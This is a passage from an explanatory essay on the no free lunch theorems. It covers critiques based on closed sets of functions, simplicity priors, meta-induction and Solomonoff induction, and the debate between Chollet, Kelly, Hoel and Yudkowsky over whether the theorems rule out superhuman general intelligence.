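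McDermott applies the idea to a travelling salesman problem with six cities, where the shortest tour has a length of 6 and the longest has a length of 32. If we swap these two values and leave the rest alone, the formerly shortest tour has a length of 32, but the six tours that differ from it by exchanging two adjacent cities still have a length of 8 each. No table of distances could produce these numbers. Each road in the original tour appears in four of the six neighbouring tours, so the lengths of those six tours must add up to at least 4 × 32 = 128, but they add up to only 48. Shuffling the values of a travelling salesman problem can therefore produce something that isn't a travelling salesman problem, so the theorems don't prevent one algorithm from beating another on all travelling salesman problems.

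Suppose we keep only the functions that never decrease from left to right, which are 000, 001, 011 and 111. This set isn't closed, because it includes 001 but not 010. To show how much an algorithm can gain from a restriction like this, the table gives the total number of queries each rule needs on these four functions and on the other four.

| Search rule | 000, 001, 011, 111 | 010, 100, 101, 110 | All eight |
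|---|---|---|---|
| Right to left | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| Middle first | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| Left to right | 9 | 5 | 14 |

On the non-decreasing functions, "right to left" dominates the other two rules, meaning that it is at least as fast as each of them on all four functions and faster on some. No other rule could beat it on any of the four, because it finds a 1 on its first query whenever there is one. This kind of ranking is impossible over all eight functions.

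On the other four functions, "right to left" takes 8 queries and "left to right" takes 5, which cancels its lead of three. McDermott stresses that the theorems apply to one fixed search space at a time. If an algorithm does well on travelling salesman problems, the compensating losses are on other functions defined on the same tours, and most of those functions would never come up in practice. The theorems don't imply that the algorithm will do badly at something else, such as fitting formulas to data.

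### Giving simple functions more weight

Restrictions such as "non-decreasing" require some knowledge of the problem. Several researchers have looked for a more general assumption that would favour structured problems without favouring any particular structure. Their main candidate is the universal distribution, which gives more weight to functions that a shorter program can generate. Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016), in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, define it as

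P(f) = c × 2^(−K(f)),

where K(f) is the Kolmogorov complexity of f (given the lists of candidates and possible values) and c makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each extra binary digit, or bit, in the shortest program halves the probability, so a function that needs ten more bits than another is about a thousand times less likely. Up to a constant factor, the distribution also gives the chance of producing f by feeding coin tosses to a general-purpose computer as its program. Everitt and colleagues consider this a natural starting point for anyone who believes that some unknown computer program generated the function.

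They prove that some algorithms do better than others under this distribution once there are enough candidates. The proof uses functions that are 1 at a single candidate and 0 everywhere else. If the 1 is at the first candidate, a short program can describe the function however many candidates there are, but there aren't enough short programs for every position. With a million candidates, at least half the positions need programs of about 19 bits or more. All these functions have the same histogram, so for large enough search spaces some of them have unequal probabilities, which violates Igel and Toussaint's condition. Everitt and colleagues show that some algorithms also do better on a practical measure, the number of queries needed to find the maximum.

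However, a computable algorithm can improve on random search by at most a constant factor. Random search needs a number of queries roughly proportional to the number of candidates, and the average number that any computable algorithm needs to find the maximum grows at least that fast. To prove this lower bound, Everitt and colleagues describe a short program that simulates the algorithm on every possible function and outputs one on which the algorithm finds the maximum last. That function is hardly more complex than the algorithm, so its probability stays above some fixed level as the search space grows.

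This kind of limit applies even to an algorithm that no computer could run. Functions with a single 1 resemble a combination lock, which gives no sign that a guess is close. Any search that doesn't repeat itself takes about 5,000 attempts on average to open a lock with 10,000 equally likely combinations. A function with a single 1 is fairly simple, because a program only needs to state where the 1 is. Everitt and colleagues show that the universal distribution always gives these functions at least some fixed share of the probability. If that share were one in a thousand, these functions alone would make any search among a million candidates take at least 500 queries on average.

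Everitt and colleagues warn against overstating the limits, since the constants may be very small. For an algorithm with a description 100 bits long, the constant in their first bound is about 2⁻¹⁰⁰. With 10³⁰ candidates, the bound then guarantees only that the algorithm needs about one query on average. The result describes how the number of queries grows as search spaces become arbitrarily large, so algorithms could still differ greatly on searches of any realistic size.

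The bounds also apply only to averages over the universal distribution. A searcher who knows more about the problem can do much better. Suppose a million candidates are in a row, and their values rise steadily to a single peak and then fall. Comparing two well-chosen points rules out a stretch at one end, so a standard method can find the peak in about 30 queries. This knowledge is quite specific and excludes most locks, whereas a general preference for simplicity excludes none of them.

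### Predicting is easier than searching

Simplicity helps more in supervised learning, where the aim is to predict values. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, argue for a bias based on Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations deserve more credence. They say this bias is universal because it doesn't favour one type of structured problem over another. They first prove that under a version of the universal distribution, some learner has an expected error rate below one half on yes-or-no questions. They call this result "extremely weak", since the error rate could be only slightly below one half and the learner may have already seen nearly all the answers.

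Their stronger result concerns a learner that picks the simplest rule consistent with the examples it has seen. If the examples are a small random sample of a large set of cases, the proportion of errors on the remaining cases is at most roughly

2 × (complexity of the true rule in bits) / (number of examples).

If the true rule takes 1,000 bits to describe and the learner sees 100,000 of a million cases, the formula gives an error rate of about 2 per cent. It leaves out some constants, which Lattimore and Hutter expect to be a few hundred bits. It holds for every sufficiently simple rule because it doesn't average over problems. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) cites this work as showing that a preference for simplicity is enough for learning when the data are simple.

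The random sample is essential. Lattimore and Hutter give the example of labelling the sixteen strings of four binary digits, where the correct label is the string's first digit. If the learner sees only the eight strings that begin with 0, the simplest rule that fits them is probably that every label is 0. It then gets the other eight strings wrong, although the true rule is very simple. Their learner also cannot be run exactly, because no procedure can calculate complexity in every case, though they suggest that ordinary compression software might approximate it.

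Accurate prediction doesn't always help with search. If a lock has 10,000 combinations, someone who predicts that each one will fail is wrong only once, but the prediction doesn't help them open the lock. Everitt and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty of search to a choice at every step between querying the point most likely to be the maximum and querying one that would reveal more about the function. They conclude that low complexity isn't enough to make a function easy to search. So even a universal preference for simplicity would help more with some kinds of task than with others.

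### Continuous spaces and contests

The condition about shuffling also explains a dispute over continuous search spaces, such as the real numbers between 0 and 1. *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* finds that algorithms tie on such spaces only in cases of little practical interest. In one of these cases, the value at each point is an independent random draw from a bell curve. Such a function almost certainly has no minimum to search for.

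Vose (2015), in *Continuous Lunches Are Not Free*, replies that the theorem holds for infinite sets, as he and two colleagues had proved in 2009. He attributes the apparent exception to considering only measurable functions. Roughly, a function is measurable if the set of points where its value is below any given level has a well-defined size. Shuffling infinitely many points can turn a measurable function into one that isn't. Vose proves that a set of measurable functions on this interval is closed under permutation only if every function in it is constant almost everywhere.

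The two sides essentially agree on the mathematics but disagree about whether to include functions so irregular that one can't assign a size to parts of them. Leaving those out restricts the set to measurable functions, and that restriction is enough for one algorithm to beat another.

Co-evolution is a different kind of exception. In co-evolution, a candidate's value comes from contests with other candidates, as when programs learn a game by playing each other. Wolpert and Macready showed in 2005 that some algorithms for such problems are better than others even on average over all possible problems. McDermott explains that an algorithm that tests its current champion only against very weak opponents wastes its time and can do systematically worse than random search. Keeping a record of the candidates already tried gives an algorithm a similar advantage, since it also avoids tests that yield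 little information.

### Does structure tell us which algorithm to use?

Wolpert replies to the critics that structure alone doesn't establish which algorithm to use. The functions that never increase from left to right (000, 100, 110 and 111) are just as orderly as the non-decreasing ones, but on them "left to right" takes 6 queries and "right to left" takes 9. Someone who knows only that the functions have some structure has no reason to prefer either rule.

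Mirror images like these also help explain why algorithms tie in Wolpert's average over all problem distributions. Reversing left and right in a distribution turns any advantage "right to left" has over "left to right" into an equal disadvantage.

Wolpert makes a similar reply to Lattimore and Hutter. In his view, they assume a particular distribution and then find that some algorithms do better under it, which is consistent with the theorems. Their claim to have found a universal bias is also open to question. Ebtekar and colleagues, including Hutter, acknowledge that simplicity depends on the description language, and that any distribution can count as a preference for short descriptions in some code.

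McDermott, who mostly sides with the critics, gives another reason why simplicity isn't enough. If hill climbing works well on a function, swapping the function's best and worst values produces one that is almost as simple, but on which a search does better by moving towards worse values than towards better ones. Assuming that functions are simple doesn't rule out such functions. Hill climbing is favoured by the more specific assumption that good candidates tend to be close to other good candidates.

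Still, an imprecise assumption can be enough to pick out a better algorithm. Suppose someone knows that the values on the three points are in order, but not whether they go up or down. If both directions are equally likely, and so are the four functions in each, there are eight equally likely cases. Over these cases, "left to right", "right to left" and "middle first" each take 15 queries in total, while a rule that tries one end, then the other end and then the middle takes 14. The gain is smaller than for someone who knows the direction.

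The two camps also disagree about whether anyone has to know the structure of the problems. Wolpert and Macready held that structure justifies choosing an algorithm only if the designer knows that structure and builds it into the algorithm. McDermott replies that an algorithm performs equally well whether or not its user knows the structure. Researchers have kept the methods that seemed to work and dropped the others, so widely used methods such as hill climbing may already suit the problems people care about, even if nobody can say exactly what those problems have in common.

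McDermott is clearly right about performance. In Wolpert's own formula, expected performance depends only on the algorithm and on P(f), not on what anybody knows about P(f). Wolpert and Macready have the better case on justification, since a good fit that nobody can identify gives nobody a reason to expect success on the next problem. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) argues that one can justify a learning method relative to a model, by showing that the method does well if the model suits the situation, but that there is no absolute justification for the model itself. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) adds that a procedure for checking whether one's assumptions are adequate would need assumptions of its own.

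McDermott tries to supply the missing assumption with the anthropic principle, the idea that we can only find ourselves in a universe where observers can exist. Evolution works only if a small change to a successful organism usually does less damage than assembling its genes at random. A universe with evolved observers must therefore have the kind of structure that makes it useful to search near good solutions. This is more informative than saying that the world has some structure, because it favours a particular family of algorithms. But the argument only concerns the conditions that produced us, and our existence doesn't rule out the many possible universes that share our entire past and then stop being orderly.

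Wolpert's rejoinder therefore defeats the argument critics sometimes make that a particular algorithm is better simply because the world has structure. One algorithm could still be better, because nobody faces the average of all distributions any more than the average of all functions. We need evidence to find out which algorithms suit the problems we meet, and it could favour one algorithm across a very wide range of them. McDermott notes that no theorem prevents a single algorithm from beating random search on every problem that people care about. Beating every rival on all those problems would be much harder, and McDermott thinks the evidence is plainly against any algorithm being able to do it.

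## Whether the ability to adapt escapes the theorems

An agent that could learn its assumptions might not need to start with the right ones. People notice which approaches work and switch to them, and this ability matters most if intelligence is defined as speed of learning. If an adaptable agent could discover which problems are common and adjust to them, it might outperform a rigid one under almost any problem distribution.

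But the agent needs a rule for drawing conclusions from its past problems, and such a rule is itself a learning algorithm. Ebtekar and colleagues show that the counting argument about learning from examples also applies to such rules.

### Learning from past problems

Suppose an agent searches ten functions in turn, each of them one of the eight functions on three points, and sees the whole function after each search. There are 8¹⁰, or about a billion, possible series of ten functions. If the first nine functions were all 001, "right to left" found a 1 on its first query every time. Eight series are still possible, one for each function that could come tenth. Across those eight, "right to left" takes an average of 1.75 queries on the tenth function, the same as any other rule.

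In general, suppose there are N problems, each a function from n inputs to k values. After m problems, k^((N−m)n) series fit what the agent has seen, and each of the kⁿ possible functions comes next in k^((N−m−1)n) of them. Ebtekar and colleagues prove this by numbering every possible problem. A series of problems then becomes a single function from positions in the series to problem numbers, and the original count applies to that function. The same step works again for an agent that tries to learn how best to learn from past problems. Experience can therefore guide an agent only if it already assumes something about how later problems resemble earlier ones.

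### A population that never adapts

Evolution looks like a counterexample, since it began with microbes that knew almost nothing and produced animals that learn well. Ebtekar and colleagues examine this with a toy model. Each creature in an infinite population carries a fixed function that maps each whole number from 0 to 18 to a number in the same range. Every day the environment presents one number, and only the creatures whose function returns that number survive. There are no mutations, but the population contains every function from the start.

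Suppose the original population had equal shares of every function, and the first three numbers are 4, 8 and 11. One creature in 19 survives each day, which leaves one in 6,859 after three days. All the survivors give the right answers for 4, 8 and 11. But if the number on day four is 0, their answers are still spread evenly over all 19 values, so again only one in 19 survives. Selection has not improved the survivors' chances on a new number.

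A small bias at the start changes this. If one creature in a thousand had the function f(x) = x and the rest were spread evenly, about 87 per cent of the creatures alive after day three would have it, and about 88 per cent of those alive would survive day four. A bias towards a different function could be useless. The remainder when x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) is divided by 19 also gives the right answers for 4, 8 and 11, but it gives 9 for 0, so every creature with that function would die on day four.

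The model is mathematically the same as Bayesian learning, where a learner starts with a probability for each hypothesis (the prior) and updates these probabilities as evidence arrives. The original population corresponds to the prior and each day's deaths to an update. If the model is a fair guide, real evolution must have started with a bias. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that this bias arose because molecules can arrange themselves into simple computing machines, so functions that simple circuits can compute would have been more common than others from the beginning.

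### Choosing the method that did worst

Researchers often choose between methods by cross-validation. They hold back part of their data, apply each method to the rest, and adopt the one that best predicts the held-back part. Wolpert compares a scientist who does this with one who uses anti-cross-validation, which chooses from the same fixed list of methods but adopts the one that predicts the held-back part worst. Each procedure is a fixed rule for turning data into predictions, so the supervised learning theorem applies to both. Averaged over all targets, the two scientists predict unseen cases equally well.

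Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, gives an example in which cross-validation and anti-cross-validation each choose between two methods. The majority method predicts that unseen cases will have whichever label was more common in the data, and the minority method predicts the other label. Suppose there are eight cases, and the four in the data all have the label 1. Cross-validation picks the majority method and predicts 1 for the other four, while anti-cross-validation picks the minority method and predicts 0. There are 16 ways to label the four unseen cases. Cross-validation predicts more labels correctly in five of them, anti-cross-validation does so in another five, and they tie in the remaining six.

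If all eight cases always had the same label, cross-validation would always be right and anti-cross-validation always wrong. The theorem guarantees that anti-cross-validation does better under some other distribution, though Wolpert acknowledges that targets favouring it are generally hard to construct. Because the two procedures make opposite predictions here, cross-validation does worse than a coin toss under any distribution that favours anti-cross-validation.

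### Following the best accessible predictor

*No Free Lunch Theorem, Inductive Skepticism, and the Optimality of Meta-induction* (2022) calls the theorem a radicalised version of the scepticism of David Hume, the eighteenth-century philosopher. Hume argued that the past success of reasoning from experience can't justify relying on it in future, because that justification would itself be reasoning from experience. In a 2019 book, the philosopher Gerhard Schurz claimed to have solved this problem with meta-induction, a strategy for predicting a series of events from the predictions and track records of other people or programs.

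The simplest version copies whichever method has done best so far. This can fail badly if a rival starts predicting poorly whenever someone copies it. Schurz's preferred version predicts a weighted average and gives more weight to methods with better records. After n predictions with m methods to draw on, its average score is below that of the best method by at most

1.77 × √(ln m / n),

where each prediction scores between 0 and 1. With ten methods, the gap is at most 0.085 after 1,000 predictions and 0.0085 after 100,000. This holds for every possible sequence of events, with no assumption about which sequences are likely. It requires graded predictions, such as a 70 per cent chance of rain, and a suitable way of scoring them. It also promises only to keep up with the best method available, which may be a poor one.

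Wolpert replies that, averaged over all sequences of 0s and 1s, meta-induction still gets the next digit right half the time, like every other method. The guarantee concerns its performance in head-to-head comparisons, like the one in which "right to left" is never far behind "middle first". The theorems allow such advantages, but Wolpert says standard Bayesian decision theory gives no reason to choose a method on that basis. The guarantee also means little for science, where researchers compare only a few theories and seldom switch between them.

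Schurz (2023), in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, answers with the familiar criticism that the uniform distribution rules out learning from the start. Under that distribution, any fixed method is almost certain to be right half the time in the long run. The sequences on which meta-induction does better than inferior methods have a total probability of zero, although there are uncountably many of them. Schurz also objects that anti-cross-validation beats cross-validation only if the cross-validator has no access to its rival's predictions. A meta-inductivist with access to them would follow them once they proved better.

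Part of the dispute is over which probability distribution is a neutral starting point. For sequences of three binary digits, the uniform distribution gives each of the eight patterns a probability of 1/8, so after two 1s the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A second distribution gives each possible number of 1s (zero, one, two or three) a probability of 1/4, divided equally among the patterns with that number. After two 1s, the chance of a third is then 3/4. Wolpert takes Schurz to favour the second distribution and objects that statistical physics relies on the first. Schurz denies favouring it and says that Wolpert confuses degrees of belief with physical chances. The first distribution is uniform over patterns and the second over the number of 1s, but only the second lets a predictor learn from earlier digits. All search algorithms perform equally well under both, because patterns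 with the same number of 1s have the same probability.

Meta-induction comes close to dominance without assuming a problem distribution, since an agent that uses it will eventually do about as well as any method it can observe. But its success depends on which methods the agent can observe, and Schurz's results don't rank two agents that can observe different methods.

### Learners that are given a model

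Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that the theorems treat a learning algorithm as a rule that takes only data, whereas many standard methods also take a model, a set of candidate hypotheses that somebody chooses for the task. Empirical risk minimisation, for instance, selects the hypothesis in the model that makes the fewest errors on the data. Because the bias is in the model, we can assess how well a method uses its model without first assessing the model itself.

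Cross-validation passes this test, with the list of methods as its model. In a simple version, each of m methods learns from the first half of n examples, and the researcher adopts the one with the fewest errors on the second half. The expected error is at most √(ln m / n) above that of the best method on the list. That is about two percentage points with 100 methods and 10,000 examples. Anti-cross-validation gets just as close to the worst method. Sterkenburg and Grünwald say they can't imagine a condition that would yield an interesting guarantee in its favour.

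This guarantee assumes that the examples are independent random draws from one source. Random sampling doesn't stop the averages from tying, but it affects which method wins by a lot and which wins by a little. Another of Wolpert's examples illustrates this. For every problem, Professors Smith and Jones each design a search algorithm, and one of the two algorithms does better. A majority forecaster expects the professor with more wins so far to win again, and a minority forecaster expects the other to win. The table shows how often each forecaster is right if there are four problems and both forecasters see the results of three, chosen at random.

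| Smith's wins out of four | Possible records | Majority forecaster right | Minority forecaster right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 4 | 2 | 100% | 0% |
| 1 or 3 | 8 | 75% | 25% |
| 2 | 6 | 0% | 100% |
| Average over all records | 16 | 50% | 50% |

The minority forecaster does well when each professor wins twice, because whoever leads after three problems has no wins left. This advantage nearly vanishes when there are many problems. With a million problems, of which the forecasters see 21, the minority forecaster can expect to lead by at most about four correct predictions in total, whatever the record. If one professor wins every time, the majority forecaster leads by almost a million. The forecasters still tie on average across all possible records, because nearly all of those records are close to even.

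Wolpert objects that guarantees like the one for cross-validation condition on the wrong thing. They fix the target and average over the data a learner might have drawn, whereas a real learner has the data and doesn't know the target. For example, if all records are equally likely, Smith has about a one in two million chance of winning all 21 of the problems the forecasters see. But if Smith did win them all, the chance of winning the next one would still be only even. So even when a misleading sample is very unlikely in advance, there can be a substantial chance that the sample a learner has seen is misleading.

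Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that random sampling is a substantial assumption and that the model still needs justification. They draw on the philosopher Elliott Sober, who argued that every inference from experience needs some assumption, but not necessarily the same one. A researcher can therefore defend the assumptions behind a particular study without first proving that nature as a whole is orderly. Those assumptions will usually rest on earlier inferences, which have assumptions of their own, so Hume's problem remains.

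The reply works better for statistical tools than for whole minds. A researcher can supply a program with a model, but an animal must get its model from evolution or experience. Once the model is fixed, the method and model together form a rule whose only input is data, and the theorems apply to that rule. Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that method and model are also hard to separate in deep learning.

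### Solomonoff induction with background information

Ebtekar and colleagues look for a starting bias that no learner could expect to improve on much. They begin with Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. It predicts a sequence of binary digits by combining the predictions of all possible programs, with more weight on shorter ones, as in the universal distribution. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* presents it as evidence that general learning is possible if the world has structure of any kind.

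Its guarantee concerns log loss, under which a predictor that gave probability p to the digit that came next loses log₂(1/p) bits. A probability of 1/8, for example, means a loss of three bits. If a program has weight w in the combination, the combination gives the whole sequence at least w times the probability that the program gives it, so the combination's total loss is at most log₂(1/w) bits greater than the program's. A program with a weight of 1/1,024 can therefore do at most 10 bits better than the combination, however long the sequence is.

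Because these weights depend on the programming language, Ebtekar and colleagues give the computer access to everything the learner already has, which they call the learner's information vantage point. Programs are then short if they are easy to specify using what the learner has. For example, the text of *Hamlet* is long, but someone who owns a copy can specify it by its title. If the learner has a more suitable programming language, the computer can use that too.

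They prove that for any rival predictor p, any data x and any background information q,

(loss of Solomonoff induction with q) − (loss of p) ≤ I(p : x | q) + c.

Here I(p : x | q) is the information about x that p contains beyond what q contains. It equals the number of bits that Solomonoff induction would save on x if it had access to p as well as q. The constant c depends only on the choice of reference computer. For 1,000 future coin tosses, Solomonoff induction will almost certainly lose about 1,000 bits, while a predictor whose code lists the results loses none. But that code contains 1,000 bits of information about the tosses, and nobody has a way to write it in advance. A second theorem makes this limit precise by showing that a design program of r bits, even with access to q and a source of random numbers, produces predictors that contain on average at most about r bits of extra information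 about x.

This guarantees only that no predictor the learner could realistically build would do much better, so the predictions may still be inaccurate. It also ignores computing time, and no computer can run Solomonoff induction exactly. The guarantee fails if the score just counts right and wrong guesses. If each bit in the sequence is the opposite of the learner's guess, every guess is wrong, but at least one of the rules "always 0" and "always 1" is right at least half the time.

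Even this ideal learner must trade one kind of adaptability for another. After a long enough run of 0s, a version that treats its whole life as one sequence becomes almost certain that the next digit is 0. A version that starts afresh with each task, and keeps the past only as background information, always leaves a reasonable chance for a 1. Ebtekar and colleagues show that the first version has the better guarantee on total lifetime loss, while the second has a guarantee for each task separately.

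No computable learner can replace this ideal at the top. In the 1960s, the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that there is no "cleverest learning machine" (recounted in Belot 2020, *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*). For any computable machine that guesses the next digit of a sequence, a program can produce a sequence that makes every guess wrong. A second machine can predict that sequence as long as the data match it, and copy the first machine's guesses if they stop matching. The second machine learns to predict every sequence the first one does, plus this one. Belot adds that any one method eventually stops making errors on only countably many of the uncountably many possible sequences. Once a method stops making errors, its guesses determine the rest of the sequence, and there are only countably many possible beginnings.

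The theorem about background information also gives a partial ordering of ideal learners. If one learner has easy access to everything another has, it can do worse than the other by only a small, fixed number of bits on any data. If each has information that the other lacks, which one predicts better depends on the data.

### How much an adaptable mind has to assume

The toy population suggests that a very weak bias may be enough. If only one creature in a million had started with f(x) = x, about 6 per cent of the survivors would get through day four, barely more than chance. But after six days with different numbers, about 98 per cent of the survivors would have that function. A population that started with one in a thousand would reach that level two days sooner. Populations with very different biases can therefore end up nearly alike, as long as they all include the right rule and none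 starts with far too many carriers of a wrong rule that takes a long time to fail.

The assumption behind cross-validation may be similarly modest. Wolpert finds it hard to express mathematically, but observes that nobody disputes it, although researchers argue about almost every other bias, including preferences for smooth or simple functions. Contests that use hidden test data depend on the assumption. Such agreement doesn't prove it true, but could let people who disagree about much else accept the same test of which agent learns faster. The result would still depend on which problems the agents had to learn, so a scale of adaptability needs a problem distribution, just as a scale of performance does. A vague distribution that most people accept might be enough to rank many pairs of agents.

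## From the theorems to the claim that no mind can be superior in general

Some writers use the no free lunch theorems to argue that no mind can be more intelligent than another in general. The argument needs roughly these steps:

1. Averaged over all possible problems, every algorithm performs equally well.
2. Every mind, whether human, animal or artificial, is an algorithm of the kind the theorems cover.
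3. So a mind that beats another on some problems must lose to it by as much on others.
4. The problems on which it loses count as much as the problems on which it wins.
5. So no mind is superior to another in general.
6. So no machine could be far superior to people in the way that forecasts of superintelligence suppose.

Step 1 is Wolpert and Macready's theorem. Step 2 is doubtful, because the theorems ignore memory and computing time, which matter when we compare whole agents. But most of the dispute is about whether losses elsewhere are unavoidable and whether they matter. Some writers also argue, without relying on the theorems, that losses are unavoidable.

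### Four versions of the argument

Chollet followed these steps most closely, in a 2017 essay on why an intelligence explosion won't happen. Yudkowsky quotes much of the essay in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017). Chollet says there is no such thing as general intelligence, and that "on an abstract level, we know this for a fact" from the no free lunch theorem. In Chollet's view, an octopus is specialised in being an octopus, and a human in being human. Chollet imagines a newborn human brain in the body of an octopus at the bottom of the sea, and asks whether it would survive more than a few days. Chollet concludes that if intelligence depends this much on a particular body, upbringing and environment, nobody can increase it without limit just by improving the brain.

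Kelly relies on the engineering maxim about trade-offs to argue that a mind that did everything would be adequate at many jobs and excellent at none. Kelly (2017) also compares minds with machines that do physical work. Machines as a class can outrun and outlift people, but no single machine beats an average person at everything that person can do. Kelly expects artificial minds to follow the same pattern and infers that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. That inference goes too far, because if we can understand the claim that no machine beats a person at everything, we can also understand what it would mean for one to do so.

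The neuroscientist Erik Hoel wrote the 2017 essay that drew the reply about humans and lizards. Hoel cites the theorems but doesn't base his argument on them, because they count every possible problem regardless of how likely it is. He treats them as one instance of a wider principle, that adapting a system to some tasks makes it worse at others, which he applies to evolution, learning and engineering.

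Hoel supports this principle mainly by imagining an organism that is fitter in every environment than anything now living there. It would have to withstand more heat than the bacteria around deep-sea vents, multiply faster than any bacterium and hunt better than a pack of orcas. We can define such an organism, but it couldn't exist. He thinks the same is true of a mind that plays perfect Go, bluffs at poker, factors enormous numbers and tells funny stories.

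Hoel has since updated the essay to acknowledge that individual AI systems can now do well at several tasks without the switching between modules he had described. He expects AI to match humans in his lifetime, but he still holds to the principle and thinks true superintelligence is impossible.

Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, draw a narrower conclusion from the theorems. They reject definitions of AGI that cover everything computable, because no finite system could meet them. They also argue that if a system divides a finite amount of energy among more and more tasks, the amount for each task approaches zero, so a system that concentrates on a few tasks should do better at those.

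Goldfeder and colleagues also deny that people are general. Many regard Magnus Carlsen as the greatest chess player ever, yet it isn't particularly difficult to write a program that plays much better. They propose that researchers aim for "superhuman adaptable intelligence" instead of AGI, meaning an AI that can learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't.

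### Would humans be no smarter than chimpanzees?

Yudkowsky says anyone who argues that superhuman general intelligence is impossible should explain why the argument doesn't also rule out humans being far more capable than chimpanzees. The theorems apply equally to people, animals and machines. If they showed that no AI could be superior to a person, they would also show that no person is superior to a lizard, or to a program that acts at random.

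The same question raises doubts about some of Chollet's other premises. Chollet says that a brain with smarter parts will have more trouble coordinating them, and that every mind is limited by its environment. MIRI's reply points out that both premises would have applied to our ancestors too, and humans still became much smarter than chimps.

One response is to accept that humans are not superior to other animals in general. Kelly comes close to this, pointing out that bacteria and cockroaches have evolved for as long as we have, and that there is no ladder with humans at the top. But humans still have nuclear weapons and octopuses don't. Yudkowsky says a similar practical gap between AI and humans would be worth worrying about, whether or not we call it a gap in intelligence.

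Hoel responded differently to the reader who raised the lizards. He said he doesn't deny that some minds are higher than others on the landscape of intelligence. He argues that the landscape has no highest peak, just as no organism has the greatest possible fitness everywhere. This avoids the absurd conclusion about lizards, but it gives up the claim that no mind is superior to another and leaves open that many possible minds are far above ours.

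Hoel accepts part of this. He distinguishes superhuman intelligence from superintelligence, by which he means something close to omniscience, and calls only the second impossible. He thinks other writers have greatly exaggerated the threat from superintelligent AI. But a commenter on the essay objected that an AI with superhuman abilities would still be a serious threat if it worked around the clock and could process a million times more information than any group of people. So even if superintelligence in Hoel's sense is impossible, that doesn't rule out a machine far more capable than people.

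### Losses on problems that never occur

The comparison with chimpanzees shows that something is wrong with the argument but doesn't identify the faulty step. Yudkowsky answers that losing on problems that never arise doesn't make a mind any worse in practice. He illustrates this with predictions of coin tosses.

Suppose a coin may be biased, and nobody knows by how much. Laplace's rule of succession says that after M heads and N tails, the probability of heads on the next toss is

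(M + 1) / (M + N + 2).

Before any tosses this gives 1/2, and after four heads and no tails it gives 5/6. The rule starts out neutral between heads and tails, and its estimate then shifts towards whichever comes up more often.

The table compares the rule with two predictors that never learn. One always gives heads a probability of 50 per cent, and the other always gives it 73 per cent. The figures are the average log loss in bits over 1,000 tosses, so lower is better.

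| Predictor | Fair coin | Coin with 73% heads | Coin with 7% heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Always 73% | 1,172 | 841 | 1,789 |
| Laplace's rule | 1,004 | 846 | 371 |

A fair coin makes every sequence of heads and tails equally likely, so the first column corresponds to the uniform average in the theorems. No predictor can do better there than one that always assigns heads a probability of 50 per cent. Laplace's rule does only about 4 bits worse, a loss Yudkowsky calls "not all that expensive", and it does about 150 and 630 bits better on the two biased coins.

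He uses the example to rank predictors roughly from least to most general, starting with a fixed guess of 73 per cent, then Laplace's rule, a human and Solomonoff induction. If a coin keeps producing one head and then two tails, Laplace's rule settles on a probability of about 1/3 for heads and keeps losing about 0.92 bits per toss. A human would soon notice the pattern and predict almost every toss. Solomonoff induction would eventually find any pattern that a short program could produce.

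This ordering is slightly weaker than dominance. On the coin with 73 per cent heads, the fixed guess is a few bits better than Laplace's rule, but its lead grows to only about 9 bits after a million tosses. On the other biased coin, it falls behind by about 1.4 bits with every toss. Yudkowsky claims only an informal ordering between predictors that are far apart. He doesn't show that humans estimate frequencies as well as Laplace's rule, and without help they may not. But a person can learn the rule and apply it with pencil and paper, whereas the rule can't learn to recognise patterns.

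The ordering also depends on facts about the world. It puts humans above Laplace's rule because the world sometimes produces patterns that humans can recognise and the rule can't. Yudkowsky gives the example of the Moon, where humans can function even though evolution never prepared them for it, because reasoning from past experience works there as it does on Earth. Human reasoning would fail if each measurement of an electron's charge were unrelated to the previous ones, but we don't live in such a universe. AISafety.info, an introductory website about AI risk, likewise says that an AGI would have to perform well only in our universe.

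The coin example also applies to Chollet's octopus, because it shows that a mind can start out specialised and still learn other things. Suppose a learner uses Laplace's rule but starts as if it had already seen 72 heads and 26 tails. Its first prediction is 73 per cent, the same as the fixed guess. If the coin has 7 per cent heads, the learner's estimate will fall to about 13 per cent after 1,000 tosses, while the fixed guess will still be 73 per cent.

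Yudkowsky says the part of the human brain that controls movement could resemble either predictor, and that only evidence can settle which. Even if that part can't adapt to eight arms, people could probably learn to control an octopus-like robot from a console, as they learn to drive cars and fly aeroplanes. Chollet is right that any mind needs some experience to adapt to a new problem, but that doesn't tell us how much. AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program, needed only three days of playing against itself to become far better at Go than any human.

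### Trade-offs and the human position

The trade-off arguments of Kelly and Hoel don't depend on a uniform average, so Yudkowsky's point about problems that never occur doesn't apply to them. A more direct reply is that trade-offs are unavoidable only on the frontier, so we need to know how close humans are to it.

Kelly argues that intelligence probably has a limit, because no physical quantity we know of is infinite. He thinks humans may be close to that limit, and asks why we couldn't already be at it. Yudkowsky calls similar reasoning "bounded, therefore harmless". A supernova isn't infinitely hot, but a fireproof suit won't protect anyone from it. We can't tell from the existence of a limit whether humans are near it.

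Chollet has since given another reason to expect a nearby limit. In a post quoted in Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Chollet describes intelligence as a conversion ratio with an upper bound, and compares improving it to making a ball rounder, which makes little difference once the ball is nearly a sphere. This could be true of learning from limited data, since no learner can extract more information than the data contain. But the comparison doesn't show that the human mind is close to the bound. Towell agrees that intelligence isn't a single number but thinks the post is mostly wrong.

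Chess suggests that humans are some distance from the frontier. A person with a chess program on a laptop can do everything the same person could do alone and can play much better chess, so if we count the two as one system, it dominates the unaided person. Goldfeder and colleagues use Carlsen's weakness against computers to show that people are specialised, but the same example shows that a human can improve enormously at one task without getting noticeably worse at others.

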